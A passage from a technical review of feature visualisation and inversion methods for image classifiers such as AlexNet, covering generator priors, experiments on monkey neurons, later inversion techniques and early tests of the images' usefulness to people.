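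The images for class neurons such as "table lamp" and "lipstick" had natural colours and often showed a single complete object. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was.

### Why fc6 works best

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 of CaffeNet, using the best settings they found for each. The generators for the two convolutional layers typically produced fragments repeated many times. Those for fc6 and fc7 produced much more coherent images, and fc6 gave the best ones. In inversion, by contrast, reconstructions from lower layers are more accurate.

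They offered two explanations. The first is that in inversion the code comes from a photograph, so it already describes one consistent scene, whereas activation maximisation has to build the code from scratch. The second is that each number in a convolutional layer describes only a small part of the image, so the search adjusts the parts separately, and nothing determines whether the picture should contain one robin or four. The fc6 neurons take input from the whole image and can represent the number, position and size of objects.

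The other explanation is that convolutional codes are harder to optimise because they are longer. The conv3 code has 64,896 numbers, almost 16 times as many as fc6.

Both explanations may be correct, and the comparison can't separate them because the convolutional layers differ from the fully connected ones in both respects. Neither explains why fc6 works better than fc7, which has the same number of neurons and also lacks a grid. The fc7 generator reconstructs photographs less accurately, which may also limit the detail in the images it generates.

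### Is it the neuron or the generator?

A photograph that activates a neuron doesn't show which part of the image the neuron responds to. If a mower on grass activates the "lawn mower" neuron, the grass may or may not contribute. Nguyen and colleagues argued that grass in a synthetic image makes it more likely that the neuron has learned to detect grass. But if mowers usually stand on grass in ImageNet photographs, the generator may draw grass around a mower even if the neuron doesn't respond to it.

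The same objection applies to whole objects. A generator trained on photographs of whole lamps may draw a whole lamp even if the neuron responds only to the shade. This possibility weakens the evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their images, that even the output layer captures a great deal of fine detail and global structure.

They compared sample images with the nearest training photographs, as Dosovitskiy and Brox had done for reconstructions, and found no evidence of memorisation. This does not answer the main objection, because a generator can add typical details such as grass without copying them from a particular photograph.

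Their main control used target networks trained on altered photographs. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's design to recognise 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. Each network had a different alteration:

| Alteration | Images for the neurons of altered classes |
|---|---|
| photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order | cut-up objects |
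| red, green and blue channels swapped | objects in the swapped colours |
| photographs blurred | objects with washed-out details |

The neurons for ordinary classes often produced coherent, sharp images with realistic colours. The generator was the same throughout and had never been trained on altered photographs, so the differences must come from the target networks. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the generator makes every image look like a normal photograph whatever the neuron responds to.

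The experiment with the 2,000-class networks doesn't establish that AlexNet's own neurons have learned the structure of whole objects. Those networks were trained to distinguish ordinary photographs from altered ones, which directly rewarded detecting layout, colour or sharpness. AlexNet was never trained to distinguish a whole cat from a cut-up one. Its "tabby cat" neuron could respond equally to both, and the generator might still produce a whole cat because it had learned from photographs of whole cats.

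A stricter control would put whole and cut-up photographs in the same class. If the method still produced only whole objects, the generator would probably be the reason. To test a smaller detail such as the grass, one could erase it from the image and check whether the activation falls.

### Standing dogs and patches of fur

Some of the images did not show whole objects. Those for dog breeds often showed fur texture instead of a dog on four legs, and the school bus could be off to one side. To find out whether the method or the neurons were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues chose five classes with such images: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They moved the photographs that showed the object in a standard, complete view, which they called canonical, into five new classes and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

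The neurons for the new classes produced canonical images, such as a terrier standing on its feet and an entire bus with wheels and windows. The neurons for the remaining photographs produced images much like the earlier ones. The generator can therefore produce a complete bus, so its failure to do so for the original neuron probably reflects what that neuron learned.

Canonical photographs were rare in the original classes. They made up 2% of the school buses, 3% of the tabby cats and 4% of the Irish terriers, compared with 31% of the table lamps and 49% of the bramblings, a species of finch. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a neuron's images lack a standard view when its training photographs are too varied. The percentages don't fit this explanation perfectly. Joysticks, whose images were often canonical, had 19%, while cups had 18%.

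The new classes were also very narrow. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 photographs, so 2% of the school buses is about 26 pictures. Nguyen and colleagues used data augmentation to expand these to the size of the other classes. The new "school bus" neuron may have learned features of these few pictures. As in the first control, the network also had to separate the two groups, so training rewarded it for detecting the standard view.

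A finding from a video-recognition network is stronger evidence that the images can reveal something about the target network. Nguyen and colleagues generated a sequence of 160 frames for each activity, and the transitions between frames weren't smooth. This suggested that the network didn't use the order of the frames. They confirmed this by shuffling the frames of a real video, which didn't substantially change the classification.

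### Other networks and faces

The fc6 generator worked well for an AlexNet trained on the MIT Places dataset, which contains scenes instead of objects. It produced recognisable images of places that are not ImageNet classes, such as ballrooms and jail cells.

The method produced worse images the less a network's design resembled CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues tried the 22-layer GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet. ResNet's images were the worst, although its top-5 accuracy was higher than GoogLeNet's (93.3% against 88.9%). The generator may suit only networks whose features resemble CaffeNet's, or the gradient may become less useful as it passes through so many layers. Either way, a network that yields clearer images hasn't necessarily learned the object better.

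Comparing networks of the same design is more informative. Networks with CaffeNet's design trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet had validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, against 57.4% for the fully trained network. The images from these two networks were recognisable but worse than those from the fully trained one. As the full network trained, its images for "swimming trunks" first showed people against a blue ocean and only later the clothing.

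For hidden neurons, the method's images often indicated the same features as those from multifaceted feature visualisation, with more realistic colours and textures and without starting from averaged photographs. However, it rendered human and animal faces poorly, so an unclear image for a hidden neuron may mean that the neuron detects faces.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tends to produce nearly the same picture every time for a given neuron. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it always produced a close-up against a green background, even from different random starts. These images resembled the nine photographs that activated the neuron most, but cardoon photographs in general are more varied. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) set out to produce more varied images for each neuron.

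They treated activation maximisation as drawing images at random from a probability distribution. For a class c, the probability of an image x is proportional to

p(x) · p(c|x),

where p(x) is the probability of the image among natural images and p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for the class. A sampler for this distribution repeats the update

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + noise.

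The ε₁ term makes the image more natural, the ε₂ term makes it more typical of the class, and random noise of size ε₃ shifts it between different possible images. Earlier methods are special cases. A search with no prior has ε₁ = ε₃ = 0 and produces fooling images. An L2 penalty corresponds to a p(x) in which pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image.

The rule uses the logarithm of the class probability, which may explain why earlier searches on the probability itself gave poor images. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If a random starting image has a 0.001 probability of being a cardoon, the gradient of the probability is a thousand times smaller than the gradient of the logarithm.

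Nguyen and colleagues applied the rule to fc6 codes instead of pixels, which requires a prior on codes. They used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover a clean code from a noisy one. If R(φ) is its output, then for noise with a small variance σ²,

∂log p(φ)/∂φ ≈ (R(φ) − φ)/σ².

To see why, suppose the clean values of a single code value follow a bell curve around 0 with variance s². The best guess of the clean value, given a noisy value v, is v·s²/(s² + σ²), so the correction is −vσ²/(s² + σ²). Dividing by σ² gives −v/(s² + σ²). This is close to −v/s², the slope of the logarithm of the bell curve at v, which points towards more common values.

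A separate seven-layer autoencoder for fc6 codes gave images no better or more varied than DGN-AM's. Combining two existing networks, the generator and AlexNet, did work. The generator produces an image from the code, AlexNet computes a new fc6 code from that image, and the new code serves as R(φ). The search thus moves the code slightly towards the one AlexNet computes from the generated image.

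The best version used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Noise this small can hardly explain the variety in the images. DGN-AM used the same noise and differed only in having ε₁ = 0, but it kept returning the same image. The learned prior therefore accounts for most of the variety. More noise often made the images worse and didn't reliably speed up the movement from one image to another. The theory doesn't strictly cover this version, because its generator was trained without added noise and isn't a true denoising autoencoder.

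The images for "volcano" showed dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one or two peaks, under skies from midday to night. The table compares the method with real photographs on two measures. Recognition is the share of images that a separate network, Inception, assigns to the intended class. Similarity is how alike pairs of images from the same class are, so a lower figure means more variety.

| Images | Recognition | Similarity within a class |
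|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 0.10 |
| Plug and Play Generative Networks | 59.6% | 0.23 |

The generated images were therefore still less varied than photographs. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report these figures for DGN-AM, and judged the improvement over it by eye.

The variety is useful for studying hidden neurons because a single best image can leave out some of what activates them. Earlier researchers had identified one conv5 neuron in AlexNet as a face detector. For this neuron, the new method produced human faces at different angles, dog faces and masks, but also houses with windows that resemble eye sockets.

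When ε₁ is too large, the prior overrides the class gradient, and the search moves among generic images that have little to do with the class. The prior also doesn't completely exclude fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images were unrecognisable but still scored highly for the requested caption.

### Evolving images for neurons in monkeys

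Like researchers who use activation maximisation, neuroscientists want to know what a neuron in the visual cortex responds to, but they can show it only a tiny fraction of all possible images and can't backpropagate through a brain. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) combined the fc6 generator with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the neuron's response to each image.

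They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. Some electrodes picked up one neuron and others a small group. Each experiment went as follows:

1. The generator draws 40 images from 40 codes. The first generation consists of grey textures.
2. The monkey looks at a fixed point while each image appears for 100 milliseconds.
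3. The program scores each code by the neuron's firing rate shortly after the image appears, minus the background rate.
4. The ten best codes pass unchanged to the next generation. The program makes 30 new ones by mixing pairs of codes, favouring those with high scores, and randomly changing some of the values.

This continued for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours. Firing in response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. Ponce and colleagues also compared each neuron's strongest response to the synthetic images with its strongest response to the reference images they showed alongside, such as faces, body parts and places. The difference was significant in 25 experiments, and in 24 of these the response to the synthetic images was stronger.

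In separate experiments on different days, one neuron repeatedly produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Of 2,550 natural images, it responded most strongly to those of monkey faces and torsos. Another site produced something resembling a person in a protective mask and gown, and the natural image that drew its strongest response showed a member of staff who visited the animals daily in those clothes.

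Ponce and colleagues also tested whether they could use the synthetic images to predict neurons' responses to new photographs. For several neurons, they found the photographs whose fc6 codes were most and least similar to the code of the synthetic image. The neurons responded more strongly to the similar photographs, and most strongly to the synthetic images. In a seventh monkey, they recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The angles in the synthetic images generally matched the neurons' preferred angles, which they had measured separately with striped patterns.

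The high firing rates were measured directly, so they don't depend on how anyone interprets the pictures. The objection about the prior still applies to what the pictures show. For example, some images had a patch of a characteristic shape to the right of centre. Ponce and colleagues attributed it to the generator because it appeared in the same place in different experiments and in some simulations without any monkey. They considered it easy to recognise and thought it didn't affect their interpretation, but a less conspicuous contribution from the generator would be harder to detect.

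Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the same approach on artificial neurons, where they could compare the results with responses to over 1.4 million ImageNet images. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" neuron, the best photograph gave an activation of 40.55 and the synthetic image 72.42. In nearly all the networks and layers they tried, including two ResNets with over 150 layers, the synthetic images typically gave higher activations than any photograph. The generator can produce images that strongly activate neurons in networks very unlike CaffeNet, even if DGN-AM's images for such networks are less recognisable.

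Xiao and Kreiman also found that generators for several other layers raised activations equally well. This is compatible with the result of Nguyen and colleagues, who had reported that fc6 gave better-looking images.

### Two generators for one neuron

Researchers have since applied activation maximisation to models of the human brain. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses the generator from DGN-AM and an evolutionary search to make images for models of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) returns to searching without a generator and uses models that predict brain-scan responses in the visual cortex. Both searches maximise a model's prediction, so the images depend on any prior and on how well the model represents the brain.

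Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, addressed the problem of the prior more directly by using the same site in a monkey's brain to guide two generators at once. These were the fc6 generator and BigGAN, which learned from ImageNet to produce realistic pictures of whole objects. The fc6 generator is more flexible and reconstructs photographs more faithfully, but its images tend to look like textures. It can also draw patterns that don't resemble any object (*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*).

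If images from both generators share a feature, the feature probably reflects the neuron rather than a quirk of one generator. At one site, the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two images evoked similar firing rates, and the curve of the bird's neck matched the curved surface, so the bird and the grass were apparently unnecessary for the response.

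Across 154 pairs of experiments, final images from the same site were only slightly more similar than those from different sites, averaging 0.414 against 0.397 on a similarity measure based on a deep network's features. Wang and Ponce interpret this as a preference for small local features that can occur in very different pictures, though the examples are more persuasive than the average similarity.

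The table gives the number of experiments in which firing increased significantly. V4 is an intermediate stage of visual processing, and PIT is the rear part of the inferior temporal cortex.

| Area | fc6 generator | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Images of whole objects were a poor way to find the features that neurons in V1 and V4 preferred. In PIT, both generators did about equally well. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators in such experiments.

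They ran the same comparison on artificial networks, and the fc6 generator reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer they tested, including the final classification layer. Texture-like images therefore activated neurons trained to recognise objects more strongly than realistic pictures of objects did. This may be partly because the fc6 generator can produce a wider range of images, but the result is another reason not to assume that a realistic picture is the one a class neuron responds to most.

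## Later inversion methods and what they recovered, 2017 to 2026

By the end of 2016, inversion methods still had two problems. The recovered image depended heavily on the natural image prior, and a trained inverter returned only one image per code, although many photographs could share the same code. Most later work on these problems used newer networks, but Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, and Rombach and colleagues (2020) inverted AlexNet, so their results are directly relevant to fc6, fc7 and fc8.

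### AlexNet with an untrained network as the prior

Ulyanov and colleagues wanted a prior that was stronger than total variation but had learned nothing from photographs. They used a convolutional generator with random weights, which turns a fixed block of random numbers z into an image f_θ(z). Here θ stands for the generator's weights. To invert the code of a photograph x₀, the program searches for the weights that minimise

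‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ(x₀)‖².

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search changes the pixels directly. This one changes the weights, and the pixels change as a result.

The usual generator has two million weights, about 13 times the number of colour values in AlexNet's input, so it can produce almost any image, including static. It works as a prior because it fits some images faster than others. Ulyanov and colleagues trained it to reproduce a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. Gradient descent fitted the first two much faster than the other two, so stopping the search early favours natural-looking images. The generator also applies the same kernels at every position, which favours images whose parts resemble one another.

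Ulyanov and colleagues inverted AlexNet's layers from conv1 to fc8 and compared the images with those from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and from the 2015 inverter. The new images were much clearer than the search's, especially at fc6 and fc7, where they were often still interpretable. The inverter's images tended towards an average. Ulyanov and colleagues compared the images by eye and did not measure image or feature error.

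The result suggests that some of the disorder in Mahendran and Vedaldi's images came from their weak prior. It doesn't establish which details the codes determine, because both methods accept any image whose code is close to the target. Ulyanov and colleagues describe their images as free of the bias of a learned prior. That is true of the generator, which is untrained, but AlexNet's learned weights can still bias the images.

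Others refined the hand-made priors. In *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of smoothing on networks newer than AlexNet. Blurring the image after every step smooths the early changes repeatedly, while blurring only the gradient smooths each change once. In activation maximisation for "king crab", blurring only the gradient produced just fine details, whereas blurring the image produced both coarse and fine ones. To test their inversions, they used a second network to classify images reconstructed from the first. This is a harder test than Mahendran and Vedaldi's, in which AlexNet labelled images that the search had fitted to AlexNet's own codes.

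### Sampling one colour value at a time

Dosovitskiy and Brox had tried in 2016 to get several different images from one code, without success. Nash, Kushman and Williams managed it for small networks in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*. Their inverter generates the image from left to right and top to bottom. For each colour value xᵢ, it predicts a probability distribution from the code φ and the values it has already chosen:

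p(x|φ) = p(x₁|φ) · p(x₂|x₁, φ) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂, φ) · …

The program draws each value at random from its distribution, so every run gives a different image. If the code fits both a red car and a blue one, the first pixel of the car may come out red, and the program then chooses later pixels to match.

Nash and colleagues inverted classifiers with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer of 256 neurons and an output layer of class scores. For a classifier of small colour photographs, samples from the fully connected layer varied clearly more than those from the second convolutional layer, but still kept the colours, object structure and scene texture. AlexNet's reconstructions change in a similar way between pool5 and fc6.

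The method also estimates how much information each layer keeps. The average of −log p(x|φ) over test images is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains about an image once the code is known. By this measure, the most information was lost between the two convolutional layers, before the fully connected one. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. In AlexNet, the largest visible loss is at fc6, but the largest loss of information could also occur earlier.

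The samples did not exactly reproduce the original's code. At the fully connected layer of the colour classifier, a sample's code was on average 0.74 from the original's, while the code of the nearest training photograph was only 0.53 away. Some of the variation between samples therefore came from errors in the inverter, not from the classifier's invariance.

### Sampling from AlexNet's codes with an invertible network

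Rombach and colleagues developed a sampling method that they could apply to AlexNet. It splits the description of an image into what the code determines and what it leaves open:

1. Train an autoencoder on photographs. Its encoder E compresses each image x into a list u of 128 numbers, and its decoder D turns the list back into an image.
2. Compute the AlexNet code φ of each photograph.
3. Train an invertible network t to turn u into another list of 128 numbers, v, with φ as an additional input. Training makes v look like random noise from a standard bell curve, whatever the code is.
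4. To invert a code, draw a new list v at random, run t backwards with that code, and decode the result. The image is D(t⁻¹(v|φ)).
5. Repeat the fourth step with the same code and different random lists.

The network t can run backwards because each of its blocks can be undone exactly. A block splits its input into two halves. It scales and shifts the first half by amounts computed only from the second half and the code, then changes the second half in the same way using the new first half. Each step leaves one half unchanged, so one can recompute the amounts from that half and the code and reverse the step.

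Apart from a constant, the training loss for one photograph is

½‖v‖² − log|det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to u. The first term alone would let the network shrink every list to zero. The second penalises shrinking.

A case with a single number shows what the network learns. Suppose u is the horizontal position of a dog's head. Among photographs with the code φ, it has an average of m and a standard deviation of s. If the network computes v = (u − a)/b, with b positive, its average loss is

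(s² + (m − a)²) / (2b²) + log b.

This is smallest when a = m and b = s, so running the network backwards gives u = m + s·v. The less closely the code determines the head's position, the larger s is and the more the head moves from sample to sample.

A detail that stays the same in every sample may come from the code or may be common to all the training photographs.

Rombach and colleagues trained the method on photographs of animals, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels. They also trained an inverter like Dosovitskiy and Brox's on the same photographs. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance for both, where a lower distance means more realistic images.

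| AlexNet code | Sampling method | Trained inverter |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| fc6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| fc7 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| fc8 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The inverter's distance is almost ten times as large for the class probabilities as for the fc8 scores, even though the probabilities contain nearly as much information. Missing information alone therefore can't explain why the inverter fails on the probabilities. Most of them are close to zero, which probably makes them hard for the inverter to use.

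The sampling method's nearly constant scores measure realism, not how much AlexNet's codes retain. The 128 numbers limit the detail the decoder can show, even at conv5. The spread of the samples is more informative. Rombach and colleagues measured this spread for FaceNet, a face-recognition network, using 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The spread grew roughly exponentially with depth, so most of the invariance arose in the deepest layers.

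### Networks that resist adversarial changes

A search without any prior produces unrecognisable images partly because ordinary networks react strongly to changes that people can't see. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, removed much of this sensitivity from the network instead of adding a prior to the search. They used adversarial training, which minimises the average of

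max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the classification error for a photograph x with label y. At each training step, the program looks for the small change δ that raises this error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed photograph. The limit on the size of δ, ε, was 3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, shifts each colour value by about two of its 256 brightness levels.

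Researchers inverted the last layer before the class scores in an ordinary and a robust version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. The search started from noise or an unrelated photograph and changed it only to bring its code, the layer's output, closer to the target's. With the ordinary version, the result often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its code nearly matched the target's. The robust version produced images that looked like the target, including when the target was an artificial pattern or a photograph from a class the network had not learned.

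When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph, the ordinary network's code could still come close to the target, but the robust network's code could not until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training. Activation maximisation also worked better on the robust network, where maximising single neurons gave recognisable features, such as stripes, without any regulariser.

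Engstrom and colleagues argue that inversions with an added prior are "not fully faithful to the model". This is fair for details that the prior might have supplied. But their own method, as they acknowledge, moves the prior into the network's training. This produces a different network, with an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9% compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. The clear images therefore don't show what an ordinary AlexNet keeps in fc7.

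Features from adversarially robust encoders also help trained inverters. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator that mirrors the encoder's design, and it reconstructed images better from a robust encoder's features than from those of standard encoders (*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*). A trained inverter doesn't need the encoder's gradient, so a smoother gradient can't fully explain why robust features give better reconstructions.

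### Class scores and a stronger generator

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues returned to inverting class scores, the equivalent of AlexNet's fc8. They inverted scores from an ordinary ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and Inception-V3. Their generator uses the BigGAN design and produces 64 × 64 pixel images. It also takes 120 random numbers as input, which let it produce different images from the same scores.

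The main change from the 2016 method is in the discriminator, which now receives the class scores s along with the image x. Its output is

(w + Ws)ᵀ Ψ(x),

where Ψ(x) is a list of features of the image. The weights w judge whether the image looks real, and the matrix W judges whether it fits the scores. A sharp picture of the wrong object should therefore get a low value. This made it possible to replace the three-part loss of 2016 with a single adversarial one.

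To compare the methods on equal terms, Teterwak and colleagues also trained Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 generator on the robust ResNet's scores. Four people then looked at pairs of reconstructions of 64 images and chose the one closer to the original.

| Comparison | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| New generator against 2016 generator, both for the robust ResNet | 87.5% to 12.5% |
| Robust against ordinary ResNet, both with the new generator | 76.5% to 23.5% |
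| Ordinary ResNet against Inception, both with the new generator | 52.7% to 47.3% |

The first comparison uses the same scores for both generators, so the difference must come from the inversion method. A similarity measure based on deep features slightly favoured the older generator, with a distance of 0.309 against 0.314. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the older generator's training, which minimised a very similar distance. The human choices support their view that earlier inverters were too weak. This is plausible for AlexNet but untested, because they didn't train the new generator on fc8. The ResNet's scores may also contain more detail than AlexNet's.

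The reconstructions generally kept colours, textures and backgrounds but lost the number and exact positions of objects, and whether the picture was mirrored. New random numbers mostly changed the pose, size and position. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the networks lost position and mirroring because they were trained on shifted and mirrored photographs. AlexNet was also trained on such photographs, yet the 2015 inverter recovered the rough positions of large objects from fc8. Another possible reason is that ResNet and Inception average each feature over all positions shortly before the class scores, while AlexNet's fc6 has separate weights for each position.

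The new reconstructions were also less accurate than they looked. When the ordinary ResNet classified a photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 49% of the time, compared with 54% for the robust version. Photographs rotated by 90 degrees produced reconstructions with good textures but badly distorted animals, which suggests that the classifier or the generator relied on animals being upright.

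### Inverters for vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which compute a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image. Most keep the grid of patches to the end and have no equivalent of AlexNet's step from pool5 to fc6.

Rathjens and colleagues trained inverters on pixel error, as in 2015, for four such networks. ViT, DeiT III and Swin classify images, and DETR locates objects. They tested the inverters for DETR on photographs from COCO and the others on ImageNet. The table gives the mean squared error at successive stages, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

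| Network | Squared pixel error at successive stages |
|---|---|
| ViT | patches 0.0002, encoder 0.0075 |
| DeiT III | patches 0.0001, encoder 0.0048 |
| Swin | patches 0.0002, then 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0078 and 0.0178 |
| DETR | convolutional layers 0.0186, encoder 0.0428, decoder 0.0641, output 0.0693 |

ViT's final error corresponds to a typical difference of about 22 brightness levels out of 256, and DETR's to about 67. Using the average COCO photograph as the reconstruction would give an error between 0.046 and 0.094, so reconstructions from DETR's last stages are close to useless by this measure.

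ViT and DeiT III therefore have no loss as severe as AlexNet's at fc6, but their codes are much larger. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, a ViT code has 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers for the patches, as many as the image has colour values and about 37 times as many as fc6. ViT classifies the image from a separate list of 768 numbers, so much of the detail in the patches may not affect the classification. An inverter for that list alone would be more comparable to one for fc7.

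Severe loss can occur without a layer like fc6. DETR's error more than doubles in the encoder, which still has a grid. Swin also keeps a grid, though merging neighbouring patches makes it coarser at each stage, and its error rises most in the last two stages.

The type of inverter also affects the results. At Swin's last stage, a chain of small inverters had a higher pixel error than the single inverter (0.0291 against 0.0178), but Swin correctly classified 46% of the chain's images and only 17% of the single inverter's. The single inverter's blurrier images did not show information about the object that was present in the code. The chain also takes fewer resources to train when there are many stages, with 96 million weights for DETR instead of 358 million.

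### Reconstruction as a comparison of encoders

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used inversion to compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of encoders with the same design. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 also learned other tasks, including writing captions and predicting hidden parts of an image.

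They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error. The decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the grid. They used images from 224 × 224 to 512 × 512 pixels. At every size the code has exactly as many numbers as the image, so a smaller code can't explain any loss. They then fed each original and its reconstruction into either SigLIP2 or another encoder, CLIP, and compared the two codes. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly closer to the originals at all four sizes.

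The additional training tasks are the most likely reason, since they reward the model for keeping more of the picture than caption matching does. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because SigLIP learned from English captions and SigLIP2 learned from captions in several languages. Using SigLIP2 as one of the models that scored the results may also have favoured it.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also studied how the codes represent colour. They computed the codes of many photographs before and after swapping red and blue, then found the matrix Q that best turned the first set into the second. Swapping the colours twice restores the photograph, so they required Q to undo itself (QQ = I). They also required it to preserve the length of the vector at each position. When they applied Q to every position in a new code, the decoder produced the picture with red and blue swapped. The codes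 therefore represent colour in a form that a single linear operation can change.

Their decoder has a fairly weak prior, which suits the comparison. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, could produce sharper pictures from the same codes, but with a greater risk of invented detail.

### Architecture, training and the loss at fc6

A fully connected layer can preserve an object's position. Nash and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits shifted, rotated and stretched on a larger canvas. One classifier connected its last convolutional grid directly to a fully connected layer, as AlexNet does. Samples from that layer kept the digit in the right place. A second classifier first took the maximum of each feature over all positions, and its samples showed the digit in different places.

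The pooling step discarded an estimated 4.5 nats of information, enough to distinguish about 90 equally likely positions, but accuracy rose from 98.7% to 98.9%. An inverter trained on squared error produced only a blur from the second classifier's code, although the samples showed that this code still contained the digit's style and rotation. AlexNet's fc6 is similar in design to the first classifier, which fits the finding that fc6 preserves rough positions.

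A good classifier does not have to lose detail before its output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes invertible classifiers, which keep everything about the image until the last step, where only the class scores are used. Combining one photograph's class scores with another's unused numbers and running the network backwards produces an image that the classifier scores exactly like the first photograph, whatever it looks like. AlexNet's loss of detail at fc6 therefore results from its particular design and training.

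Training can remove information even in a network without fully connected layers, such as SqueezeNet. Rombach and colleagues followed SqueezeNet as it learned to recognise digits with random colours. After 4,000 training steps, the code in a late layer explained 38% of the variation in background colour and 3% of the variation in the digit. After 36,000 steps, the figures were 3% and 36%. Colour was useless for this task but helps to classify many ImageNet objects, which may be why AlexNet keeps it as far as fc8.

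The training procedure can also change how much an inverter recovers, even when the task stays the same. DeiT III and ViT have the same architecture and both classify images, but DeiT III learned from fewer photographs with more artificial variation, and its reconstruction error was about a third lower.

For AlexNet, the 2015 autoencoders are still the best evidence that the classification objective explains most of the information loss. A better prior or inverter can make a reconstruction clearer and recover details that a weaker one missed, but it can't restore what the code no longer contains. No one has yet measured how much of AlexNet's 16-point rise in image error between pool5 and fc6 would remain with the best newer inverter.

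## Tests of what the images tell people, 2017 to 2026

Until 2017, researchers mostly judged these images by eye. The 13 participants in Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 study only chose which version of a reconstruction was easier to understand, and nobody tested what they had learned about AlexNet. Later researchers gave people tasks with right and wrong answers, but mostly studied newer networks. Of these later tests, only the 2023 experiments on model metamers included AlexNet. Model metamers are images matched to a photograph's code without a strong prior.

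### The 2017 method and its claim

Most of the tests concern the method in *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article that made activation maximisation a standard tool. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published an image for every channel of GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, and released their code. A channel is a grid of neurons that apply the same kernel at different positions, and the search for each image maximised the channel's average activation.

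The method uses no generator. One can describe any image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to ripples a few pixels wide. The search adjusts a list of numbers z, which sets the strength and position of each wave, and computes the image as

x = F⁻¹(w · z).

F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds up the waves. The fixed weights w are larger for gradual waves, which are stronger in photographs. If w is 10 for a gradual wave and 1 for a fine one, a step of plain gradient ascent changes the gradual wave 100 times as much for the same gradient in the image, because w multiplies both the gradient for z and z itself when it is turned back into an image. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps adding to it. At each step, the program also shifts the image randomly, as DeepDream does, and rotates and rescales it slightly.

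Researchers could instead search a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation is more informative because it can separate what activates a unit from what often appears with it. For example, photographs of dogs usually show both eyes and fur, so they don't reveal which of the two a unit responds to.

For one unit, a single search produced an image of eyes and the curved top of a dog's head. The program then made several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

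Olah and colleagues did not expect such images alone to give a fully satisfactory understanding. In a post about their follow-up article, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), they acknowledged that their earlier work had not explained how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objected that using a natural image prior is already a way of interpreting the network, before anyone looks at the picture, because the prior expresses the network's state in terms of natural images. He suggested showing many images of a state instead of one.

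### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

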